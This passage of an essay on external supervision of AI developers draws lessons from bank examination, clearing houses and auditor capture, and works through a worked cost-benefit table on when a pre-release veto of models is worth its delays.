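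Supervisors also need a way to check what a company reports about itself. In the United States, bank examiners re-rate large individual loans, and an adverse rating can force a bank to set aside more money against losses. Such reviews would catch some of the loan officers in the study by McNamara and colleagues, who kept their borrowers' ratings too favourable. AI evaluators could similarly be allowed to reclassify a developer's incidents from the raw logs rather than rely on the developer's summary.

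The history of bank supervision also gives some support to starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, a private association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them. It published what it found and could suspend or expel those that failed. The banks accepted this partly because a panic at one could spread to the rest, and because an expelled bank would lose a service it needed every day. AI developers share the first motive, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict laws for all. But they have no common service to exclude a developer from, so the threat of exclusion would have to come from cloud providers and insurers.

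Supervisors can come to see things as the company does, even without bribery. The people best able to check a new model have often worked for a developer, or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, declared interests, a waiting period before a supervisor may join a developer, and a published record of every limit on access. They also want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can see whether a power has fallen out of use. They accept that supervisors will still depend on the developer to some extent, because only the developer can explain parts of its system. Their simplest test is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Arthur Andersen, for example, signed Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it millions of dollars.

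### The price of stopping

Holding back a model also hurts people who would have benefited from it. If a model helps doctors find tumours or programmers repair insecure software, a three-month delay harms their patients and customers even if the developer loses nothing. A supervisor who hears only about accidents may forget these people, because nobody campaigns for the would-be users of a product that does not exist yet.

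Whether a veto is worth this cost depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of serious flaws and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of sound models. Suppose also that each flaw would cause $1 billion of harm and each three-month delay costs users $100 million.

| In 100 models | 20 have a serious flaw | One has a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models stopped, on average | 16 | 0.8 |
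| Sound models stopped, on average | 8 | 9.9 |
| Harm avoided, in $ million | 16,000 | 800 |
| Cost of delay to users, in $ million | 2,400 | 1,070 |

The veto is clearly worthwhile if a fifth of the models have dangerous flaws, but costs more than it saves if only one in 100 does. This supports limiting the veto to models above a stated level of capability, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, since dangerous flaws are probably more common or more harmful in those models. If each flaw could cause $100 billion of harm, though, the veto would be worth having even if only one model in 100 were flawed.

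Giving several people a veto makes false alarms more frequent. If ten reviewers each object to a sound model 5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, about 40 percent of sound models will draw at least one objection. A company that lets one objection hold a launch indefinitely would struggle to release models, and would soon look for reviewers who never object.

An objection could instead hold the launch for a short time, and someone else would then have to decide whether to extend the hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to have this kind of emergency stop. Only the independent body could extend it, and the developer would have a fast right of appeal. On the figures above, a three-day hold would cost users a little over $3 million. At that cost, a company could let a junior evaluator order a hold because a result looked wrong to her, before she had worked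 out why.
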